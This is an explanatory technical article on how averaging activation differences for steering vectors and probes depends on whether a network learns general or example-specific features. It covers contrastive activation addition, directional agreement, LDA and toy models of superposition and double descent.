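# How feature generalisation affects the reliability of activation-based interpretability and steering in neural networks

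## Activations, features, steering vectors and three meanings of generalisation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. Activation-based interpretability studies these intermediate numbers to find out what a network represents about its input. Steering changes them while the network runs in order to change its output. Both practices rely heavily on averages. To study flattery in a language model, for instance, a researcher typically averages its internal numbers over many flattering answers and over many frank ones, and treats the difference between the two averages as the model's representation of flattery. How informative these averages are depends on whether the network processes the separate examples in the same way, which in turn depends on whether it learned a property that the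 examples share or learned the examples one by one during training.

### Activations and features

Many of the relevant experiments use language models, which predict the next piece of a text. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Every layer then updates each token's vector using information from other tokens. The vector that a layer computes for a token in a given input is called an activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, uses Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Every token has an activation at every layer, so a researcher has to choose which tokens and layers to study.

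A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French or the speaker being angry. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and preferred one only tentatively. They were more confident that networks store features as directions in the space of activations. If French has the direction W₁ and anger the direction W₂, the activation for an angry French sentence contains x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where x₁ and x₂ are how strongly each feature is present. The best-known illustration comes from older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to expect this arrangement. Each layer begins with a linear operation (multiply and add), so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction.

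This idea is the linear representation hypothesis. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits it into the claim that networks store features as directions and the claim that a linear operation is enough to read them back. A more familiar split is between a strong version, which holds that all features are directions, and a weak version, which holds that some are. The strong version is almost certainly false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is true but hard to test, because anyone can dismiss a counterexample as a feature the hypothesis doesn't cover.

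Lee and colleagues propose that every claim of this kind should name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. Researchers most easily forget the dataset. One well-known set of word vectors reached 75% accuracy on an early test of analogies but less than 30% on a larger one, so the directions that seemed to encode relations between words did so only for some words.

### How to build and apply a steering vector

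A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The usual method is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Braun's thesis illustrates it with a question that offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Option A is to wait, and option B is to take the money now. The behaviour of interest is a preference for the quick reward.

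1. Write the question out twice, ending one copy with the answer B (impatient) and the other with A (patient).
2. Run the model on each copy and record the activation at a chosen layer, at the token where the answers differ. Braun used layer 13.
3. Subtract the patient activation from the impatient one. The result is an activation difference.
4. Do the same for many other questions about patience and take the mean of the differences. That mean is the steering vector, s.
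5. Give the model a new prompt and, as it writes its answer, replace the activation a at the chosen layer with a + λs. The number λ is the strength; a negative λ should make the model more patient.

The subtraction in step 3 removes much of what the two copies have in common, such as the wording of the question, but it does not isolate impatience because the copies also differ in their answer letter, A or B. Panickssery and colleagues found that the letter alone always separates the activations into two groups. If B is the impatient answer about as often as A across many questions, the letter's contribution should mostly cancel.

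Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used an earlier method, described in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, that relied on one pair of prompts instead of an average over many. They subtracted the activations for the word "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the scaled result to the model's activations on another prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered one with a declaration of love. One pair can therefore be enough, but Panickssery and colleagues report that the single-pair method did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, and they averaged over hundreds of varied pairs to reduce noise.

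That justification assumes that whatever varies from pair to pair is noise around a common signal. If the model represents each case in its own way, the variation is part of what the model uses, and averaging removes much of it.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe reads activations without changing them. It is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to detect from an activation whether the input has some property. A logistic regression probe, for example, learns one weight for each number in the activation, multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability. Its weights therefore define a direction, as a steering vector does, but training adjusts that direction to separate the two classes as well as possible, whereas a steering vector only joins their means. A probe's accuracy depends a good deal on how the property is defined.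 Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and how to write each activation as a sum of a few of them. It is designed to deal with superposition, Elhage and colleagues' term for a network storing more features than its activations have dimensions. Superposition is possible because a high-dimensional space has a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, and because only a few features are present in any one input. Individual neurons then respond to several unrelated things, which the dictionary is an attempt to separate.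 One well-known dictionary entry, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, represents the Golden Gate Bridge; when researchers amplified it, the model's text drifted towards the bridge. A direction is presumably included in the dictionary because it helps reconstruct many activations, so a feature that serves a single training example would be unlikely to appear there.

### Three things that researchers call generalisation

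In machine learning, generalisation usually means that a network performs well on data it did not see in training. We call this network generalisation. Researchers can measure it from the network's outputs, without examining its internals.

Feature generalisation is a property of a network's internal features. The network uses a general feature in the same way across many inputs that share a property, whereas an example-specific feature responds to one or a few training examples. Braun lists a similar idea, universality, among the properties a direction may have, meaning that the direction stays the same in every context. He points out that if the direction varies, control would need a different vector for each context.

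Generalisation can also refer to whether a tool, such as a steering vector or a probe, works on inputs other than the examples used to make it, though this is better called transfer.

The argument that network generalisation and feature generalisation bring about transfer has five steps, each of which could fail independently. First, training on varied data leads a network to learn what its examples have in common. Second, the network uses the same feature for new cases. Third, the activation differences for separate examples therefore point in similar directions. Fourth, their mean is therefore close to each of them. Fifth, because the mean is close to the differences used to compute it, it should also work as a steering vector for other inputs.

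A network can learn facts well without storing them all in the same way. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on models that had learned both the capitals of countries and the chief executives of companies well. A single linear map captured the relation between country and capital, but not the one between company and chief executive. In later experiments, linear maps tended to emerge for relations whose terms often occur together in the training data. This is a correlation, and the survey treats the cause as an open question. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models by several methods to show the same odd habit about equally often. Interpretability tools still recovered the habit far more easily from some models than from others, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar internals.

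Failed steering does not prove that a network relies on example-specific features either. Braun mentions other possible causes: the vector may disturb a second feature that overlaps with the intended one, it may push activations to values that later layers did not receive in training, or different prompts may need different strengths. Transfer can also succeed for a bad reason, such as when a probe for dishonesty has learned the topic of the dishonest examples and the new data share that topic.

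### A shared detector and a lookup table

Suppose two networks are trained on a thousand questions, each offering a choice between a small early reward and a large late one, and both networks always choose the early reward. One network detects that a question offers this kind of choice. The other has memorised which letter to give for each question. Nobody could distinguish the two networks by their answers to the training questions.

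*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) describes how the second kind of network might work. In the crudest design, each memorised text would have its own neuron, which fires only for that text and triggers the stored continuation. This would waste neurons, but the network could instead pack the detectors into superposition. They would hardly interfere with each other, because only one memorised text is present at a time. Henighan and colleagues contrast this kind of "single data point feature" with a "generalizing feature", and suggest that networks memorise when they operate on single data point features. They call the theory naive and expect it to be too simple.

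The two networks should look different inside. In a layer with only four numbers, each question that offers the choice would add roughly (1, 0, 0, 0) to the activation of the network with the shared detector, plus a contribution from the rest of the question's content. In the lookup network, the first question might add (1, 0, 0, 0), the second (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on for four questions. These vectors are at right angles to each other, so their mean does not closely resemble any of them. A fifth question would activate the shared detector but have no entry in the lookup table. The difference between the networks should shrink towards the output, because both have to produce the same few answer letters, and the lookup network's last layers must bring its separate entries together to do that. A researcher who measured only those layers could mistake a lookup table for a general feature.

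There is some evidence that networks memorise in more varied ways than they generalise. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random labels, which can only be learned by memorising individual examples. It summed up the result as one way to learn and "N ways to Memorize". However, the study compared different networks, and the argument about averages needs a comparison between inputs within one network.

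### Large models do both

Few networks outside the laboratory purely memorise or purely generalise. According to the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, training favours shared solutions because they apply to more examples and so receive more frequent and consistent updates. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) found that all layers learn preferentially from examples that share features. Even a network that ends up memorising has therefore probably learned some general features. Users also want both abilities. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) notes that a useful language model should recall facts exactly and also compose new sentences.

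A model can memorise and generalise on the same input. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports experiments on language models that had memorised wrong answers to reasoning problems. In one simplified example, A's mentor is B and B's mentor is C, but the training data give D as the mentor of A's mentor. The models computed both the correct answer and the memorised one. Removing B from the internal computation impaired both, so *Reason to Rote* concludes that memorising relied on the general mechanism. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, report a clearer separation. They find that memorising and generalising differ at the level of neurons, and that researchers can push a model towards one or the other as it runs. These findings are in some tension, though two mechanisms can share early steps and still differ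 in some of their neurons.

"Memoriser" and "generaliser" describe a model's behaviour on a set of inputs, so it makes little sense to apply either label to a large model as a whole. For example, the same model may have a general feature for refusing harmful requests but store information about each chief executive separately.

A model's outputs do not reliably show whether it is relying on memorisation or on general features. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) notes that a prominent definition of memorisation is the verbatim reproduction of training text. A model that recites a poem meets that definition, but it may still use general features of grammar and metre to do so.

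### What counts as reliable

For steering, reliability has to cover the size of the effect, its consistency across inputs, and its transfer to new kinds of prompt. Braun measures size using the scores a model gives to two possible answers before converting them into probabilities. He subtracts the score of the other answer from the score of the one that shows the behaviour, and the effect is how much steering raises this gap. Steerability is how much the behaviour changes as the strength of the vector rises. Following earlier work, Braun computes it as the slope of the average gap over strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Panickssery and colleagues report probabilities instead. On questions about whether a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 would accept correction by humans, the average probability of the accepting answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted.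 For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, adding the vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it was meant to raise it.

A steering vector can have a positive mean effect even if it has the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. For example, if a vector raises the gap by 3 on four questions out of five and lowers it by 2 on the fifth, the mean effect is an increase of 2. An input is anti-steerable if steering pushes the behaviour in the opposite direction from the one intended, and Braun measures consistency by the share of such inputs.

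Transfer is a matter of degree. Panickssery and colleagues built their vectors from multiple-choice questions and tested them on 50 further questions in the same format, which is the easy case. They also prompted the model for free-form answers and had GPT-4 rate how strongly each one showed the behaviour. Those prompts were out-of-distribution, meaning they came from a different kind of data than the examples used to build the vector. A vector that works only in the easy case may represent something about multiple-choice questions instead of the behaviour.

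For reading activations, reliability means accuracy on new data, and this again depends on how much the new data differs from the training data. Researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random input with the property than to a random input without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe can show that a property is present in the activations, but even a perfect score doesn't show that the network uses it. Lee and colleagues insist on this distinction between forming a representation and using it. Showing that the output depends on the property takes an intervention such as steering.

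## What an average of activation differences keeps and loses

Simple algebra shows, for any network, how much of the individual activation differences a steering vector keeps. It also shows that low agreement among the differences can come either from noise that averaging removes or from real variation in how the network handles its inputs.

### A shared part and a remainder

Write the activation difference for pair i as

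dᵢ = c + eᵢ

where c is the same for every pair and eᵢ is a remainder specific to pair i. For the questions about patience, c might be a general feature for preferring the quick reward. The remainder would include the answer letter and anything that the model computes only for that question.

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) splits single activations in a similar way, into αᵢf + b + vᵢ. Here f is the direction for the behaviour, αᵢ is its strength in example i, and b is an offset common to all the model's activations. The paper calls vᵢ noise but defines it as information about behaviour that the other examples do not share. If the noise vectors are independent and centred on zero, their average shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows, so the mean activation approaches αf + b, where α is the average strength.

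The offset b is irrelevant, but averaging preserves it because all the activations share it. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then found the words each mean most resembled. All three lists began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the model's mean activation on ordinary training text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and the sports list included "victorious".

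Activation differences do not need this correction, because both members of a pair contain the offset, so it cancels. Other irrelevant material may cancel only in part. If B is the impatient answer in 60% of the questions and A in 40%, the steering vector still contains a fifth of the difference between the two letters, and adding more questions in the same proportions won't remove it. *Genesis Steering* (2026) gives a condition under which the irrelevant parts cancel completely. If the activations in each class are symmetric about a common axis, every point has an equally likely mirror image across that axis, and the components perpendicular to it average to zero. Without a condition like this, c is whatever the pairs have in common on average, which may not be the behaviour.

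### The best single vector

Suppose a researcher has to choose one vector v to stand in for all N differences, and judges it by the squared distance between v and each difference. Let s be the mean of the differences and let ‖x‖ stand for the length of a vector x. Then

average of ‖dᵢ − v‖² = average of ‖dᵢ − s‖² + ‖s − v‖²

There is no cross term because the deviations from s add up to zero. The choice of v affects only the last term, which vanishes when v = s, so the mean is the best constant. The other term on the right is the variance of the differences around their mean, which the steering vector discards. Setting v to zero shows that the average squared length of the differences is ‖s‖² plus that variance. The steering vector therefore keeps a share equal to ‖s‖² divided by the average of ‖dᵢ‖².

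Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved the same result for any distribution of pairs with finite means. The result is only weakly reassuring because it is so general: the mean is also the best constant for a network that works as a lookup table, where even the best constant is poor. Im and Li note that the mean need not be best for each sample. The theorem also measures error as distance between activations, and a small distance can have a large effect on the output or none.

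The steering vector s does not depend on how the researcher pairs patient activations with impatient ones, because it equals the difference between the two class means. But Braun points out that the individual differences do depend on the pairing, and so does any measure of how well they agree.

### Agreement and the length of the mean

Directional agreement is the mean cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector computed from them:

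A = average of (dᵢ · s) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖s‖)

It is 1 if all the differences point the same way. Its relation to the agreement between pairs of differences is easiest to see when every difference has length 1. The squared length of the mean is then the sum of all N² dot products between differences, divided by N². N of those products match a difference with itself and equal 1. The other N(N − 1) are cosines between two separate differences, with an average that we can call r. So

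‖s‖² = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) r

For unit-length differences, directional agreement equals the length of the mean, because the average of dᵢ · s is s · s, or ‖s‖², and dividing by ‖s‖ leaves ‖s‖. Agreement with the mean therefore looks much better than agreement between pairs. With many differences and an average pairwise cosine r of only 0.1, directional agreement is about 0.32. Even when r is zero, directional agreement across N differences is 1/√N, because each difference is itself part of the mean.

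Real differences vary in length, but the same cancellation occurs. Braun divided the length of each difference by the length of the steering vector for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The ratio centred near 2 for the behaviours easiest to steer and averaged more than 4 for the hardest. Since the average of the squared lengths is at least the square of the average length, a mean ratio of 2 means the steering vector keeps at most a quarter of the differences' average squared length, and a mean ratio of 4 means it keeps at most a sixteenth. So even where steering works well, the vector omits most of what distinguishes the two members of a pair.

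### Three sets of differences

If a hundred differences share a part c of length 1, and each has a remainder of length 3 at right angles to c and to all the other remainders, then each difference has length √10. The cosine between any two is 1/10, so they look almost unrelated. The steering vector is their mean. Because the remainders point in a hundred separate directions, their mean has length only 3/√100 = 0.3, while the shared part keeps its length of 1. The cosine between the steering vector and c is therefore 1/√1.09, or about 0.96. Averaging removes 89% of the average squared length but keeps the shared part. A single pair would give a cosine of only 0.32, which may be part of why steering vectors made from one pair of prompts worked so inconsistently.

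Without the shared part, each difference consists only of its remainder. The mean then has length 0.3 and a cosine of 0.1 with each of the differences used to compute it. A new difference, whose remainder points in yet another direction, has a cosine of zero with the mean. The same happens in the lookup network, in the layers where its stored entries are separate. The steering vector has a definite direction and is slightly similar to all its training examples, but it represents nothing that a new example has.

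Activation differences can also point in opposite directions along a single line. Suppose 70% of them equal a unit vector u and 30% equal −u. Their mean is 0.4u, which points in the majority's direction and opposite to the minority's. Adding no vector leaves a squared error of 1 in every case. Adding the mean lowers the error to 0.36 for each majority case but raises it to 1.96 for each minority case. The average error still falls to 0.84, the lowest that any constant vector can achieve.

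| Set of differences | Agreement with 100 training differences | Mean cosine with new differences | Agreement with 10,000 training differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part plus noise | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| No shared part | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 70% against 30% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Opposed directions of this kind occur in real models. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) collected activations for true and false statements that one number is larger than another, and for similar statements with "smaller". True and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two kinds of statement in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter version. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations contain a feature for truth and other features that correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another, and that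 the directions of separation depend on which is more prominent.

Marks and Tegmark also added mean-difference vectors to the activations to make each model treat false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepts the false statements as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the vector from "larger" statements alone scored 0.71, and the one from both kinds together scored 0.26. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two vectors scored 0.67 and 0.66. The opposed parts may have cancelled in the smaller model and left a shorter vector, which would explain the drop, but they did not test this. They found the drop surprising because probes trained on both kinds of statement classified the Spanish examples more accurately than probes trained on one.

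### Noise or heterogeneity

The noisy set and the 70/30 set have similar directional agreement, 0.33 and 0.40, but steering should work on nearly every input in the noisy set and fail on 30% of inputs in the 70/30 set. Directional agreement alone doesn't distinguish the two sets, even with a larger sample. The spread of cosines between the vector and held-out differences, which weren't used to compute it, does distinguish them, but this information is lost if a researcher reports only the mean. Every held-out cosine is about 0.30 in the noisy set and either 1 or −1 in the 70/30 set.

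Larger samples help detect the case with no shared part, where the mean keeps shrinking and changing direction as examples accumulate. Braun ran a version of this check by drawing random subsets from 500 pairs and comparing each subset's steering vector with the vector from all 500. For most of his 36 behaviours, the cosine passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The subsets were part of the full set, which inflates the similarity, but if the differences had no shared part, the expected cosine would be only √(100/500), or about 0.45, for 100 pairs and 0.55 for 150. So the differences for most of these behaviours do have a shared part, although it could be, say, an imbalance in the answer letters rather than the behaviour itself.

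*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that vectors from 5 to 30 pairs varied so much that they hid the differences between prompt types. Vectors from 200 to 500 pairs had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other. This stability does not show that the vector suits most inputs. In the 70/30 set, the direction also settles quickly, but it stays wrong for the minority however many examples the researcher adds.

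Remainders that come from noise tend to spread over many directions, whereas those that arise because the model handles the inputs in a few distinct ways are concentrated in a few directions. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) uses this idea for steering. It groups the activations with and without the behaviour into K clusters each, and computes a vector from each source cluster to each target cluster. It writes each of these local vectors as the global mean plus deviations along a small number of principal axes (the directions in which the local vectors vary most). With five clusters on each side, the deviations span at most eight dimensions out of thousands. That limit follows from the number of clusters, so it is not evidence that the model has only a few ways of representing a concept. Such evidence would require the clusters to predict the differences for new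 pairs better than the global mean does.

### When the discarded part matters

A large variance around the mean is harmful only if later layers use what varies, and activations contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained probes to predict people's years of birth from the activations of Llama 2 7B, then tested whether each probe's direction affected the model's answer. They took the component along that direction from one person's activation and put it into another's. With an ordinary least-squares probe (one fitted only to minimise squared prediction error), the model's error relative to the first person's decade of birth stayed at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With a probe that also penalised large weights, the swap cut the error to 7.1.

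A direction can carry real information that the model barely uses. In a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also tested, the least-squares probe predicted well on held-out data, but steering along its direction barely changed the output. High variance doesn't imply importance either. In Llama 2 7B, the variance along the penalised probe's direction was 3.83, while the direction of greatest variance had 25,570 and the probe gave it little weight. The amount of variance a steering vector discards is therefore a poor guide to how much of the behaviour it misses.

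The gradient gᵢ, which lists how fast the output changes with each number in the activation for input i, is a better guide to the effect of adding a vector. For a small vector v, the output changes by approximately the dot product gᵢ · v, with an error that grows with the square of v's length. If the later layers were linear, the gradient would be the same for every input, and the effect of the average vector would equal the average effect of the individual differences. In a nonlinear network, the gradient can change with the input, so these two effects can differ.

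The hundred differences from before show that averaging can remove much more of the squared length than of the effect. Suppose first that the output depends only on the shared direction c. Each difference raises the output by 1 on its own input, and so does the mean, even though it loses 89% of the squared length. Now take the set with no shared part, and suppose that the output for each input depends only on the direction of that input's own remainder. Each difference then raises the output by 3, but the mean raises it by only 0.03. A lookup table should behave roughly like this second case, with large effects from the individual differences and almost none from their average.

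Even when all the differences lie along one direction, a threshold can make the effect of adding their mean differ from the average effect of adding each one separately. Suppose a feature starts at zero and a later neuron responds only to the amount by which the feature exceeds 1.5. If half the differences add 2 to the feature and half add nothing, their effects on the neuron are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. The mean difference adds 1, which is below the threshold, so it has no effect.

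Averages of effects can also mislead, because large effects of opposite sign cancel. In *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026) steered a model that generates particle collisions, using a vector meant to change the mass of one particle, the Z boson, and leave other particles alone. They chose the vector by its average squared alignment with the gradients, because a small average response could hide large shifts up and down in individual collisions. The model's outputs are physical quantities, so they could measure the result directly. Steering moved the Z boson's mass between about 80 and 105 GeV (its true value is 91), with little change elsewhere in the spectrum. It also broadened the peak around that mass, as one would expect if the same vector shifted different collisions by different amounts.

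### Separability and linear discriminant analysis

Directional agreement compares differences. Another measure, the separability index d′, compares the activations themselves. Braun projects every activation onto the line through the two class means, which reduces each to a single number, and computes

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where m₊ and σ₊² are the mean and variance of the numbers for activations that show the behaviour, and m₋ and σ₋² are those for the rest. A d′ of 3 means that the class means are three typical standard deviations apart.

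Directional agreement and d′ can diverge. Suppose that every pair differs by exactly the same vector, of length 1, but the questions vary along the same line with a standard deviation of 2. Directional agreement is then 1, but d′ is only 0.5, because a patient answer to one question may lie further along the line than an impatient answer to another. In the noisy set above, agreement is low but d′ could be very high, because the remainders are perpendicular to the shared direction. In practice, Braun and colleagues found that the two measures correlate across behaviours, and that higher values of both are associated with more successful steering.

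Like directional agreement, d′ is inflated when computed on the examples that produced the vector. If both classes were random draws from the same distribution, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, 500 examples of each would give a d′ of about 4 along the line between their means. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the bias should be smaller, but it is still a reason to measure d′ on held-out activations.

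The line between the means is rarely the best one for telling the classes apart. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for the direction that maximises the distance between the class means relative to the spread within each class. The solution is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means and Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much activations of the same class vary in each direction and how those variations go together. In effect, LDA divides the mean difference by this spread. Take two numbers that each differ by 1 between the classes, with within-class variances of 1 and 100. The difference of means is (1, 1), but the LDA direction is (1, 0.01), which almost ignores the noisier number. Its d′ is about 1.0, compared with 0.2 for the difference of means. As Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation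 Steering in Language Models*, note, the two directions coincide when the within-class spread is the same in all directions.

A direction that is better for classification is not necessarily better for steering. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which a model represents truth and an unrelated feature along non-perpendicular directions. The unrelated feature varies equally among true and false statements, so it cancels in the difference of means, leaving the truth direction. But it still affects the activations of individual statements, so a classifier is more accurate if its direction tilts away from that feature. If truth lies along (1, 0) and the other feature along (1, 1), the classifier's direction will be close to (1, −1). Adding that vector to an activation would increase truth but also reduce the other feature. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) makes the same distinction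 between the direction in which an activation moves when a statement's truth value flips and the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

Dividing by the spread can also let a tiny accidental correlation dominate the probe. In the analysis by Emneby and colleagues, a least-squares probe weights each principal axis by its covariance with the target divided by its variance. An axis with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, while one with covariance 1 and variance 4 gets 0.25. A penalty on large weights adds a constant to the divisor. If the constant is 1, the weights become about 0.001 and 0.2. As the penalty grows, the probe moves from an LDA-like direction towards the plain covariance with the target. For two equally common classes, that covariance direction is the difference of means, the usual steering vector. An intermediate penalty steered Llama 2 7B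 best, although Emneby and colleagues studied numerical targets rather than pairs of opposite behaviours.

Separation along an LDA direction is easy to overrate in high dimensions, because a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can separate almost any two groups of 500 points. Braun fitted LDA to 500 activations of each class and found the classes fully separated even for behaviours that steered badly. Across the 36 behaviours, d′ along the LDA direction did not correlate significantly with d′ along the difference of means.

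Both directions start from the difference between the class means, so neither separates classes that differ only in spread. If a feature takes the values 2 and −2 equally often in impatient answers and is always 0 in patient ones, its mean is zero in both classes and the steering vector has no component along it, even though its absolute value separates them perfectly. Pham and colleagues try to recover such features by mapping activations into a larger space with a function that includes an absolute value, which turns a difference in spread into a difference in means. Their proof that this helps assumes that features are independent and normally distributed. It also relies on the sum of the variance gaps across features, so a feature that varies more in one class can offset another that varies less.

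## Synthetic networks that store examples or general features

Researchers can see most clearly whether a network stores examples or general features when they generate the data themselves, because they then know the true features. Experiments with such data mainly concern the first two steps of the argument, from varied training data to a feature that the network reuses on new cases. Some compare tiny networks trained on datasets of different sizes, and others follow a single network that first memorises sums and later learns to add.

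### Ten thousand features in two dimensions

Each input in the toy model of Henighan and colleagues is a list of 10,000 numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a typical input has about ten active features. They rescaled every input to length 1. The network compresses the input x into a hidden vector h of only two numbers, then tries to rebuild the input from it:

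h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has one column of two numbers for each feature, and Wᵀ is its transpose. The vector b is a list of 10,000 offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden vector h is the activation. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′ over a set of T examples. Henighan and colleagues varied T and trained every network for 50,000 updates, each computed on the whole training set.

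Two numbers can't hold 10,000 features separately, so the question is what the network represents instead. To find out, they measured how much of the hidden space each training example has to itself, which they call its dimensionality:

D(Xᵢ) = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the hidden vector for example Xᵢ, ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all training examples, including Xᵢ. An example whose vector is at right angles to all the others scores 1. If the vectors of T examples are equally spaced around a circle, the sum is ‖hᵢ‖² times T/2, so each example scores 2/T. The same formula gives a feature's dimensionality if the columns of W replace the hidden vectors.

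### Polygons of examples, then a pentagon of features

In the networks trained on few examples, the examples scored 2/T, and the hidden vectors, when plotted, formed a regular polygon with one training example at each corner. The plotted columns of W were scattered without order. A researcher looking for features would therefore have missed the network's simple organisation.

The polygon works because the examples hardly overlap. Any two have only about a 1% chance of sharing an active feature, and the network never receives two at once. Suppose five examples share no features and sit at the corners of a pentagon, a distance R from the centre. When the network receives one of them, Wᵀh is the sum of all five stored examples, each multiplied by the dot product between its corner and h. That dot product is R² for the correct example, 0.31R² for its two neighbours, and negative for the other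 two. An offset that subtracts 0.31R² times each stored value leaves only the correct example after the ReLU, and an R of about 1.2 makes the copy exact. With more examples, the neighbours are closer together and the polygon has to be larger, which fits the finding that the hidden vectors grew longer until T reached about 30. Henighan and colleagues note that this scheme could store any number of perpendicular examples with unlimited numerical precision.

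With large training sets, five columns of W form a clean pentagon, and the network largely ignores the other 9,995 features. The five scored somewhat less than the expected 2/5, probably because the ignored features still make many small contributions to the sum. The pentagon applies to new inputs as well as training inputs, so these five features are general.

Between the two extremes, neither examples nor features formed a clear shape. As the dataset grew through this range, the test loss (the error on new inputs) rose and then fell a second time, a pattern known as double descent. Henighan and colleagues averaged the test loss over four networks at each dataset size, and this average peaked at about 1.01. Because every input has length 1, a network that always output zeros would have a test loss of exactly 1, slightly better than the trained networks at the peak.

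### Replications and a correction

In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn reported that he repeated the experiment and found the same three ranges at different values of T. His networks began to learn general features at about T = 20,000, compared with 5,000 in the original, and the middle range began near 100 instead of 700. His test loss also climbed as high as 5,000. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the discrepancies. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, made each one more common, and still found similar shapes and double descent. He also found double descent with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the two layers, and concluded that double descent is probably a regular phenomenon.

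Jermyn then asked what determines the point at which general features appear. One possibility was that the polygon eventually incurs too much weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Changing the penalty did not move the point, which is evidence against this explanation. The other possibility was that a network needs several examples of each feature, in different combinations, to distinguish it from the others. When he varied how rare the features were, general features appeared once each had occurred roughly ten times in the training set. The pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden dimensions.

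A network can also store an example alongside general features. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, repeating one of them five times. The repeated example took one of the five places that general features would otherwise have filled. Repeating it two or three times had no such effect.

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan later revised their account of the middle range in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), a collection of preliminary results. After trying many learning rates (the size of each training update), they concluded that the disorder came from failed optimisation. The memorising solution gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, or some 500 appearances of each feature. The figure of ten appearances therefore reflects the particular training procedure, and with a better optimiser the network would have kept memorising on larger datasets.

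They also found that the network memorises differently as the dataset grows. Above about 1,000 examples, overlaps make exact storage impossible, and the network begins to store clusters of examples that share features. Such a feature represents more than one example but not every input with the shared property, so it is between example-specific and general.

### What averaging would do to these networks

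Henighan and colleagues did not steer their networks, but we can infer some of what would happen from the equations. At T = 500, each feature appears in an average of 0.5 examples, so a researcher would have too few examples to average and would need a broader property, such as containing at least one of the first 200 features. About 90 of the 500 examples would have this property. If the corners of the polygon only record which example is which, these 90 would sit at unrelated corners and have no shared part, so their mean would have a length of about R/√90, or roughly a tenth of R.

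Averaging over new inputs would be more misleading. Because h = Wx is linear, adding feature k to any input moves the hidden vector along the column Wₖ, apart from the effect of rescaling. The activation differences would therefore point in almost the same direction, even in a network that only memorises. But if only one training example contained feature k, Wₖ points towards that example's corner, so adding Wₖ to an activation would push the network to reproduce all ten or so of the example's features, not just feature k. A layer that is close to linear in its input can thus produce high directional agreement whatever the network has learned.

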